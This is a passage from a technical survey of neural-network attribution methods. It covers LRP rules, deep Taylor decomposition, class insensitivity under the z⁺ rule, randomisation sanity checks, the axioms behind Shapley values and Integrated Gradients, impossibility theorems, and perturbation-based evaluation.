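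Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions, and therefore the limit on where roots can lie. But the slopes would then vary from point to point, and the formula for a network with n layers would need derivatives of order n. Nobody knows how such long chains of derivatives behave.

### Testing where the roots fall

Sixt and Landgraf also tested the training-free version on a three-layer ReLU network with ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. They gave the network random weights and non-positive biases and left it untrained, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. For 1,000 random inputs with a score above 0.1, they calculated the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

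If the roots were valid, their gradients would always match those at the input. None of the four rules tested (LRP-0, w², z⁺ and LRP-γ with γ = 1) achieved this. For LRP-γ, only 38.70 percent of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and even this may overstate the share of valid roots, because two separate linear regions can have the same gradient. For the same rule, the network gave exactly the same output at the root as at the input in 13.85 percent of cases. This share should have been zero, because such a root can't be used to explain the input's score.

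In the pseudocode, the distance from the input to the root depends on the neuron's relevance, but the formula in the paper's text uses the neuron's output. These agree only when relevance and output are equal. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the points counted in the percentages were not the roots that the theory prescribes. The percentages also come from one small untrained network, and Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions. The failure doesn't depend on either detail, since it occurs for h₁ with the formula from the text.

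### Taylor expansions as a way of designing rules

Montavon and colleagues claim only to expand a simplified neuron in which cₖ is constant, which they use in place of the exact relevance. The expansion is exact for that neuron. Sixt and Landgraf accept that a constant factor could be a good local approximation if the root stays in the input's linear region. But the method doesn't ensure that it stays there, and Montavon and colleagues give no bound on the error when it leaves. The argument can therefore motivate a rule without guaranteeing that the resulting heatmap is right.

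LRP's developers have often treated the theory in roughly this way. The 2019 chapter recommends composites on practical grounds. In a passage that Sixt and Landgraf quote, it tells users to inspect their network and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". AttnLRP likewise derives a rule from a Taylor expansion and judges the method by perturbation tests. Neither approach needs unique root points, but they don't answer the objection. Sixt's doctoral thesis (2024) repeats the verdict that the theory is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient × input.

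Sixt and Landgraf also point out that deep Taylor decomposition, unlike Shapley's solution, has no set of conditions that only it satisfies. The optimal-transport derivation of LRP needs no root points, but its reference can be chosen as freely as a root point.

Even as a heuristic, the theory gives each step a clear meaning. The z⁺ rule compares a neuron's current state with one in which all its helpful inputs have shrunk by the same proportion until it just switches off. The w² rule compares it with the nearest state in which it switches off, whether or not the layer below could produce that state. If one of these comparisons seems more sensible for a given layer, that is a reason to use the corresponding rule. The even split in the table also corresponds to a comparison, with a state in which x₁ falls by a third, x₂ falls by two thirds and x₃ rises by two thirds. It is hard to think of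 a reason to care about that comparison, and any such reason would have to come from outside the theory.

The heuristic also produced usable rules. Montavon and colleagues compared heatmaps from these rules by eye with those from the older LRP rules on digits, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. The older rules' setting α = 2, β = 1, which suits CaffeNet, gave heatmaps that were too sparse on GoogleNet and contained a lot of negative relevance on the digits. The rules from deep Taylor decomposition gave similar heatmaps on all three and had no parameters to tune. But the older rules gave sharper heatmaps, put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and showed less of the grid pattern that convolutional layers can leave. Montavon and colleagues could not explain these advantages, and left open whether a refined version of the theory could reproduce them.

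## Whether heatmaps depend on the whole network

LRP applies its propagation rules repeatedly, so a rule that makes sense for one neuron can still fail over a dozen layers. Sixt and colleagues proved in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that the z⁺ rule fails this way. The more layers the network has, the less the rule's heatmaps depend on the layers near the output. Those layers determine whether the network outputs "cat" or "dog", so a heatmap that barely depends on them can't explain that output.

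### Multiplying non-negative fractions

The z⁺ rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in nonnegative fractions that sum to 1. In the three-feature network with input (1, 1, 1), these fractions are (2/3, 1/3, 0) for h₁ and (0, 1/2, 1/2) for h₂. Each neuron's fractions form a column of a matrix, and multiplying this matrix by the upper layer's relevances gives the lower layer's. In a deep network, the heatmap is the product of all the layers' matrices, applied to the relevances at the top.

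With one hidden layer, the heatmap depends heavily on where the relevance starts. A relevance of 3 produces the heatmap (2, 1, 0) if it starts at h₁ and (0, 1.5, 1.5) if it starts at h₂. Adding layers shrinks this difference. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The table shows where one unit of relevance ends up.

| Layers | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron | Difference in first entry |
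|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 4 | (0.5749, 0.4251) | (0.5668, 0.4332) | 0.0081 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two columns by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the columns become identical in the limit. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another has rank one, and it turns every starting relevance into a multiple of the same pattern. The layers above can then only rescale the heatmap or reverse its sign. Software usually normalises heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the scale.

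The heatmap still depends on the picture and the lower layers, because the fractions come from the activations and weights in those layers. This is why such heatmaps can look sensible and follow the object's outlines.

### The shrinking cone

Sixt and colleagues proved the general result for matrices of any size. The columns of the first matrix, drawn as arrows, all point into the region where no coordinate is negative, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix mixes these arrows in non-negative amounts, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. Further multiplication narrows the cone until only one direction is left.

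The rigorous proof tracks the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns. This cosine never falls and can't exceed 1, so it must approach a limit. That limit must be 1, because otherwise the cosine would grow by at least some fixed factor infinitely often and eventually exceed 1.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices whose sizes stay bounded and whose entries approach a limit. The limiting matrix must have no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when no lower neuron receives relevance from both of the corresponding upper neurons, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). The difference between these two columns is multiplied by 1 at every layer, so it never shrinks.

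Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated it using random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16. Products of the non-negative matrices approached a single direction exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the remaining differences were within rounding error.

Fully connected layers satisfy the theorem's conditions. In convolutional layers, relevance converges more slowly across the whole image because each neuron passes relevance only to a small patch. If the patches don't overlap, relevance converges separately at each location.

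The theorem does not apply to LRP-0 because LRP-0's fractions can be negative. For example, the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also sum to 1, but if every layer uses them, their first entries differ by 2 after one layer and by 16 after four. Information from the output is preserved in this case, but the messages also grow, which makes LRP-0 heatmaps noisy.

### Cats, dogs and random relevance

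Sixt and colleagues tested whether this happens in trained networks, using 200 images for each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For one picture, they used the z⁺ rule to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After both heatmaps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they differed by only 0.000371. This failure to distinguish between classes is called class insensitivity.

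They also compared each test image's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a randomly chosen class. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

In a more direct test, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevances in an upper layer with two sets of random numbers, propagated each set down through the network, and measured the cosine similarity between the results. Under the z⁺ rule, the median similarity in the six-layer network was above 0.999999, so propagation through even a shallow network can remove almost all the difference between two sets of starting relevances.

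Deep Taylor decomposition failed these tests, as did Excitation Backprop, another method that uses the z⁺ rule. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although the theorem doesn't cover it because some of its fractions are negative. Raising α to 5 and β to 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16, but the heatmaps became noisier and the convergence on ResNet-50 was still considerable.

PatternAttribution, which combines the weights with an estimate of the signal in the data, also failed. Guided Backprop, Deconvnet and RectGrad, which discard negative or small values during the backward pass, failed as well. The evidence in *When Explanations Lie* for these four methods is mainly experimental.

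DeepLIFT was the only modified backward method that passed. It explains the difference between the network's output on the actual input and on a reference input, and it tracks positive and negative relevance separately. In a linear layer, negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, so the two affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, each type of relevance was propagated through a chain of non-negative matrices, and the method converged like the others. This is good evidence that the missing negative terms cause the convergence.

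In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrote VGG-16 as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights. They then applied LRP-ε, which normally stays close to gradient × input and avoids the problem. But on the rewritten network, randomising the last three layers barely changed how the heatmap ranked the pixels, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. They attribute this to the non-negative matrices. The SSIM was much lower, between 0.45 and 0.56, so the conclusion can depend on the similarity measure.

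The same heatmaps located objects well. Their strongest pixel lay on the labelled object in 82 to 87 percent of the test pictures, compared with at most 68 percent for LRP-γ on the original network. A method can therefore locate objects well even when its heatmaps barely depend on the layers that classify them.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because the standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture. It is also easy to blame the network for a strange heatmap when nobody knows what the right one looks like. They add that the problem may be harmless in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and the rest of the image contains little conflicting evidence.

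### How far mixed rules help

The composite that Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested did separate the dog from the cat. Sixt and colleagues tested two similar composites, which used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the heatmaps now changed when the upper layers changed, but mostly in how much relevance each region received. The details that stood out within a region stayed the same, because convergence began again as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers.

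A composite can therefore show which part of the picture supported "dog". It is less reliable for showing which details of the dog mattered.

On ResNet-50, the composites did not solve even the global problem. The network has a single fully connected layer, and the layer below it averages over all locations, so every location receives the same relevance vector in the backward pass. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 locations, so a few overlapping patches are enough to mix relevance from the whole image. Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-γ, which keeps some of the negative messages and is common in later composites.

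Another remedy, Contrastive LRP, subtracts the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. The result depends on the class, but if the two heatmaps are nearly identical, the subtraction leaves a tiny remainder, which normalisation enlarges. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the method does not change the underlying convergence.

Class insensitivity also occurs outside this family. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods that build heatmaps from a layer's activations, such as variants of Grad-CAM, produce nearly identical heatmaps for different classes. The rank-one theorem doesn't apply to those methods, so similar heatmaps for two classes don't prove that relevance has converged.

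### Testing explanations by randomising weights

The work of Sixt and colleagues grew out of a test proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The test compares a trained network's heatmaps with those it produces after some or all of its weights are replaced with random ones. A heatmap that stays the same without the trained weights can't help anyone find out what the network learned or where it goes wrong.

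In the cascading version, the experimenter randomises the top layer first and then works down to the input. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps using SSIM, rank correlation and a measure of edge patterns. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly changed. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but Guided Backprop also failed their version of the test.

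The result for gradient × input depended on whether the signs of the scores were taken into account. The outline of a bird was still visible in its heatmaps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because each score is multiplied by the pixel's own value. But the signs had become random, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. A person who looks only at the strength of the colours could easily miss this change.

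Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using any network. Its output looked much like some of the heatmaps. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, and Guided Backprop still marked most of a digit's strokes as relevant.

When Sixt and colleagues extended the cascading test to LRP and related methods, the results fell into the same two groups as in the class comparison. For the z⁺ rule, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap. The theorem predicts this, because randomising that layer changes only the number that multiplies a fixed pattern.

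### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, objected to using this test to rank methods. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the original LRP paper. They first noted that Guided Backprop and several LRP variants did poorly when the weights were randomised, but clearly outperformed gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in occlusion tests, which hide the most relevant patches and measure the drop in the prediction.

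Part of their explanation is that noisy heatmaps score well on the test. SSIM depends on the covariance of two heatmaps, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Binder and colleagues proved that, among heatmaps whose covariance isn't negative, those with zero covariance have the lowest expected similarity. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get the best score while explaining nothing. They proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their success in the test.

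The effect of noise seems fairly small, though. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging heatmaps over 50 slightly altered copies of each picture. Gradient-based methods then scored worse, and the z⁺ rule's score barely moved. The largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. They also proposed a version of the test that avoids similarity measures and checks whether heatmaps become more disordered once every layer is random. No method was consistently best on it.

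Binder and colleagues also argue that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers pass on no signal from a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot respond to it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more of the original network. When the researchers randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the old ones because much of the signal bypassed that layer. A heatmap that changed completely would therefore have misrepresented the network.

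Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of inputs, equal in number, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the neuron's weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the large inputs' total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' second theorem shows that the small inputs have at most about a 3 percent chance of outweighing them. The theorem covers only a single neuron, so for whole networks they rely on examples in which bright regions of the heatmap remained after randomisation.

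Binder and colleagues accept that a parameter change that alters the network's behaviour should also alter the explanation. In their view, the similarity score can show whether randomisation had any effect, but not which of two methods that pass the test is better. They also concede that occlusion is imperfect, since it produces unnatural pictures and its results depend on the method used to hide a patch.

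This convincingly answers anyone who ranks methods by their similarity scores. It does not affect the rank-one theorem, whose proof uses neither random weights nor a similarity score. It also doesn't explain the cat and dog heatmaps, which came from a single trained network with all its weights intact. A method can get good occlusion results and still be insensitive to class, because in a picture of one object, a method that marks any object will mark the right one. The LRP heatmaps in Binder and colleagues' VGG-16 example came from a composite with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, which avoids the worst of the problem.

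The choice of task can also change the test's result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld put several objects into each picture and trained different networks to classify different ones. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original test, highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. Comparing networks trained for different tasks is a fairer test of whether a method responds to learning, but it doesn't test whether one network's heatmaps differ between classes.

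### Information used, or a score for each pixel

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a different explanation of why these heatmaps change little when the network's weights are randomised. They group the z⁺ rule with Guided Backprop and RectGrad because all three remove negative terms during the backward pass. They prove that such a rule approximately reproduces the input image in a random network with one large hidden layer, if the weights are drawn from a distribution that favours no direction.

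A ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if its weight vector makes an acute angle with the input. The gradient adds up the weight vectors of the active neurons with both positive and negative factors, so they largely cancel. If all the factors are positive, the components along the input add up while the perpendicular ones cancel, so the sum points along the input. The same happens with new random weights, so randomising the upper layers changes the heatmap little.

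In trained networks, the heatmap matches the input less closely. It keeps the object's edges but loses much of the background, because the background doesn't activate neurons in the higher layers. Zheng and colleagues therefore interpret these heatmaps as showing the input information that the network used, rather than as scoring each pixel. Their account also explains the good occlusion results, since hiding pixels that feed many active neurons is likely to disrupt the prediction. If they are right, a pixel's relevance under the z⁺ rule is not a reliable measure of how much that pixel mattered to the chosen class, even though the relevances add up to the class score.

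Zheng and colleagues tested this account against both earlier ones on VGG-16. When they set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, the heatmaps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the rank-one account, which they interpret as predicting no change. But removing so many weights can create zero or orthogonal columns, which the theorem of Sixt and colleagues explicitly excludes. The evidence against the large-activation account is more direct. In the higher layers, heatmaps computed from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations became nearly the same as those computed from only the smallest tenth of the nonzero ones, so activation size can't be the deciding factor there.

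Zheng and colleagues also rescaled Guided Backprop heatmaps to the range of ordinary pictures and fed them back into a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.47 percent accuracy. The classifier was more often right about a picture when it made a similar decision on that picture's heatmap. They did not repeat this experiment with LRP.

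## Axioms for attribution and theorems about their limits

Sixt and colleagues found class insensitivity by testing existing methods, whereas work on axioms starts with conditions that an attribution method should meet, then looks for methods that meet them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) took this approach in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because they could not think of an experiment that would separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network, or from the side effects of altering the image.

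### Shapley's axioms

Shapley's theorem is about players who share the payoff of a joint project. In attribution, the players are the features, and v(S) is the network's output when only the features in the set S are present. The four conditions from the first section have standard names: efficiency (the shares add up to the total), symmetry (interchangeable features get equal shares), dummy (a feature that never changes the output gets zero) and additivity (a feature's share for v + w is its share for v plus its share for w).

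Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides, write the only solution as

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order, so this is the average over all orders described earlier.

The standard uniqueness proof writes v as a sum of simple games. Each has a fixed value if all the features in some set T are present, and is zero otherwise. In such a game the features outside T are dummies and those inside are interchangeable, so the first three conditions give the features in T equal shares. Additivity then determines the shares for v. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine these shares even if they hold only for the games built from v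 by leaving out features and adding or subtracting the results.

In the three-feature network, with absent features set to zero, adding x₁ raises the score by 4 when neither other feature is present, 5 when only x₂ is present, 3 when only x₃ is present, and 5 when both are. The Shapley weights for these cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives x₁ a share of 4.33. The shares of x₂ and x₃ are 0.83 and −2.17. For comparison, LRP-0 gave the three features 5, 1 and −3.

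### Integrated Gradients and its uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to design Integrated Gradients. Its sum of slopes along the straight line from a reference x′ to the input x is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (slope for xᵢ at x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Under the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, if an input differs from the reference in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom for f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so its slope at x = 2 is zero. At that point, Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 attributes the full output of 1 to x, because the slope is 1 along half of a path of length 2. Sundararajan and colleagues say LRP addresses this problem, but LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator also gives x zero attribution here,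 because the hidden neuron outputs zero and the whole score comes from the output's bias.

Integrated Gradients attributions also sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, and the method satisfies the dummy and symmetry axioms. It is linear, so the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. It is also implementation invariant, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

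The paper argues for uniqueness in two steps. First, it claims that only path methods, which add up slopes along some path from the reference to the input, satisfy conservation, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. It cites a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing for this claim. Second, it claims that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false as stated. Friedman's theorem applies to costs that never fall when demand rises and shares that are never negative, and it covers only averages over monotone paths, on which each feature moves toward its final value without reversing. A network's score can fall as well as rise, so attributions may be negative and non-monotone paths become possible.

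A simple example is f = x₁x₂ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The path first goes once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Integrating the partial derivatives of f along this path attributes −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. These sum to 1, the change in f, and path methods of this kind also satisfy the other three axioms. No average over monotone paths could produce the −1, because f never falls on the unit square when either feature rises.

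Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the function never decreases on the way from the reference to the input. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with conservation, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages over monotone paths. Their proof covers smooth functions and, under a further condition on the paths, extends to ReLU networks.

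Many methods satisfy every axiom on the list. One is Shapley's method, which averages over paths that switch on one feature at a time. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to x₁, while Shapley's method gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and colleagues, citing Lerma and Lucas, add that single paths other than the one used by Integrated Gradients can also satisfy all the axioms. The symmetry axiom only restricts features with equal values, so the path can bend at other inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) has since proposed further sets of axioms to single out Integrated Gradients.

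On ReLU networks without biases, LRP-0 has all of these properties too. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every neuron's total by the same number, so no neuron switches on or off along the line from zero to the input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, so Integrated Gradients from zero equals gradient × input, which equals LRP-0. In the three-feature network, all three methods give (5, 1, −3).

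### Two networks, one function

The rules that people use to improve on LRP-0 fail implementation invariance. Consider these two networks:

- f = max(0, x₁)
- g = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₂)

The two networks give the same output for every input, and x₂ doesn't affect that output. For the input (1, 3), the output is 1. In g, the positive contributions to the output are 1 and 3, so the z⁺ rule assigns three quarters of the relevance to x₂.

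| Rule | Heatmap for f | Heatmap for g |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | (1, 0) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| z⁺ | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.75) |

All six heatmaps conserve the score. LRP-γ and the z⁺ rule also violate the dummy axiom, since they give relevance to a feature that makes no difference to the score. The z⁺ rule isn't linear. For max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) at the input (3, 1), linearity requires relevances of (3, −1), but the rule gives (2, 0).

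*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies the same trick to an image classifier in which some image regions have no connection to the output. An extra layer adds contributions from those regions, and the next layer cancels them. The classifier still computes the same function, but the z⁺ rule now assigns nearly all the relevance to the disconnected regions.

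The best-known counterexample to implementation invariance for LRP, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, depends on how LRP treats biases. The networks max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)) compute the same function, and both output 1 at the input (3, 1). If the biases are left out of the denominator, the LRP heatmaps are (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), which violates implementation invariance. If the denominator includes them, LRP-0 again equals gradient × input and gives (3, −1) for both networks, but the relevances then sum to 2 instead of 1, which violates conservation.

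In practice, the difference may come from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales and shifts each neuron's value by fixed amounts after training. A programmer can merge it into the neighbouring convolutional layer without changing the function, but the heatmap may change. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) examines a remedy called canonization, which rewrites a network in a standard form before LRP runs. Canonization handles familiar patterns such as batch normalisation, but equivalent networks can differ in many other ways.

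AttnLRP has a similar problem with products. It gives each of two factors half the relevance, so its attributions for a longer product depend on how the factors are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the factors when the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). Integrated Gradients and Shapley's method, with zero as the reference, assign 8 to each factor in both cases.

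Attention without a softmax is a product of queries, keys and values, and either the queries and keys or the keys and values can be multiplied first. In small models of this kind trained on handwritten digits, You and colleagues found that the two orders gave attribution scores that were not fully correlated. The softmax in ordinary attention prevents this choice of order, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about ordinary transformers.

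LRP's proponents intend it to depend on the network's structure, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents propagation methods as deliberately building that structure into the explanation. This makes sense for someone who wants to know how a network arrived at its score, since g does compute a term from x₂ before cancelling it. But the z⁺ heatmap for g would mislead someone who wants to know which features the score depends on.

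### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) examines whether a user can infer from an attribution how a model's output would respond to a change in one feature. Its main theorem covers methods that are both conservative and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. For rich enough classes of models, these methods can do no better than guessing at how the output would respond.

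Two models with a single feature show why:

- A = max(0, x)
- B = 2 max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 2)

Suppose two models, A and B, each take a single input x, and both output 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 3. If x increases slightly above 3, A's output rises and B's falls. With 0 as the reference, any method that satisfies conservation must give x an attribution of 3 in both models. A user who wants a higher score can't tell from this number whether to raise or lower x.

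The general proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and receives that number as its attribution. To construct it, the proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it farther away, where the reference lies. Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, a linear method must treat each function separately, and conservation then fixes each feature's share.

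For any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, there are therefore two models with the same attribution. A test that uses only the attribution must treat both models alike. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's lowest chance of detecting the behaviour across all models that have it, and specificity is its lowest chance of ruling the behaviour out across all models that lack it. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

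The theorem makes two main assumptions. The reference must lie, at least some of the time, outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The class of models must also include the piecewise linear functions the proof constructs, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. The result fails for linear models, where the attributions reveal the behaviour exactly. Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise the theorem as a proof that conservation and linearity can't coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

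The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions work on trained networks, using ten networks on each of eight datasets. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output, and another was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which is a demanding standard because people usually read heatmaps by region.

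None of the LRP rules discussed here clearly falls under the theorem. The theorem defines an attribution method as a mapping from a function, a reference and an input, which excludes rules whose heatmaps depend on how the function is implemented. The z⁺ rule also fails linearity. LRP-0 isn't conservative on ReLU networks with biases, and networks without biases can't represent models like B.

The example still applies to some rules, such as the z⁺ rule, which gives x a relevance of 3 in both A and B, just as Integrated Gradients does. LRP-0 gives 3 in A and −3 in B, so its sign correctly shows which way the score will move. It can do this only because it breaks conservation, with the bias in B absorbing the other 6. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. On ReLU networks, LRP-0 is also reliable for such changes whenever the feature isn't zero,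 but both methods can fail over a wider range.

### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model many times. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, the user tries n random values within a range δ and reports a dependence if the output changes noticeably for at least one of them. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds L. A bump of height ε in the output must then be about 2ε/L wide, so each random value has a chance of about 2ε/(Lδ) of landing on it. The test never reports a dependence that doesn't exist, and it finds a real one with probability

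1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each try has a 40 percent chance of success, and five tries find the dependence 92 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a success rate above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and the calculation requires a known limit on the slope. LRP needs only one backward pass, but it has no such success rate for the task.

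### A machine-checked theorem about rankings

In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues published an impossibility theorem, with a proof in Lean, about rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. One of their examples is a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Retraining the model with a different random seed can change which of the two matters more.

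The proof requires only two equally good models that rank two features in opposite orders. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and if it is also complete, it must place one feature above the other. It therefore can't be faithful to both models. To avoid this conflict, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importance scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie between such features. They recommend at least 25 models, which reduces the rate of reversals to below 1 percent.

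Lean verifies that the conclusion follows whenever two such models exist. The paper also relies on axioms about training to show that in gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, the dominant feature in a correlated group gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others, where ρ is the correlation. For ρ = 0.8, the factor is 2.8. Lean verified this formula, but Caraker and colleagues had to add a correction to match their measurements.

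The machine check doesn't certify any network's heatmap. A heatmap explains one prediction of one network with fixed weights, so there is no second model whose results could conflict with it. The theorem would apply to LRP if someone ranked correlated features by the average size of their relevances over many inputs and expected the ranking to stay the same after retraining.

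## What experiments show about heatmaps

None of the theorems so far shows whether a heatmap marks the pixels that a particular trained network relied on. That depends on what the network learned, so researchers have to measure it, and most start by corrupting the input.

### Removing the most relevant regions first

If a heatmap is right, destroying the regions it ranks highest should make the score fall quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a general test for images. All five of them had also worked on the original LRP paper. They divided each picture into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, starting with the most relevant. After 100 squares, 15.7 percent of the picture had gone. The result is the average drop in the score f over L replacements:

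AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ (f before any replacement − f after k replacements), for k = 0 to L

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger area means a better ranking. In the three-feature network with input (1, 1, 1), LRP-0 ranks x₁ first and x₂ second. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 3 to −2, and setting x₂ to zero as well brings it to −1. The drops from the original score are 0, 5 and 4, so the AOPC, which is their average, is 3. Removing x₂ before x₁ gives drops of 0, 1 and 4 and an AOPC of 1.67. The test uses only the order of the features, so the z⁺ heatmap (2, 1, 0) gets the same AOPC as the LRP-0 heatmap (5, 1, −3). This holds even though the z⁺ heatmap assigns zero to x₃, which lowers the score.

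Samek and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity maps, which show the size of the gradient, and with deconvolution, a modified backward pass that discards negative signals. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections, ImageNet and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three, with LRP-ε slightly ahead of α = 2, β = 1. They had not tuned either rule for the test. LRP's heatmaps were also less noisy, judging by file size. On ImageNet, its average heatmap was 13 kilobytes as a JPEG, compared with 18 for deconvolution and 22 for sensitivity maps. File size is weak evidence, though, since a blank heatmap would be even smaller.

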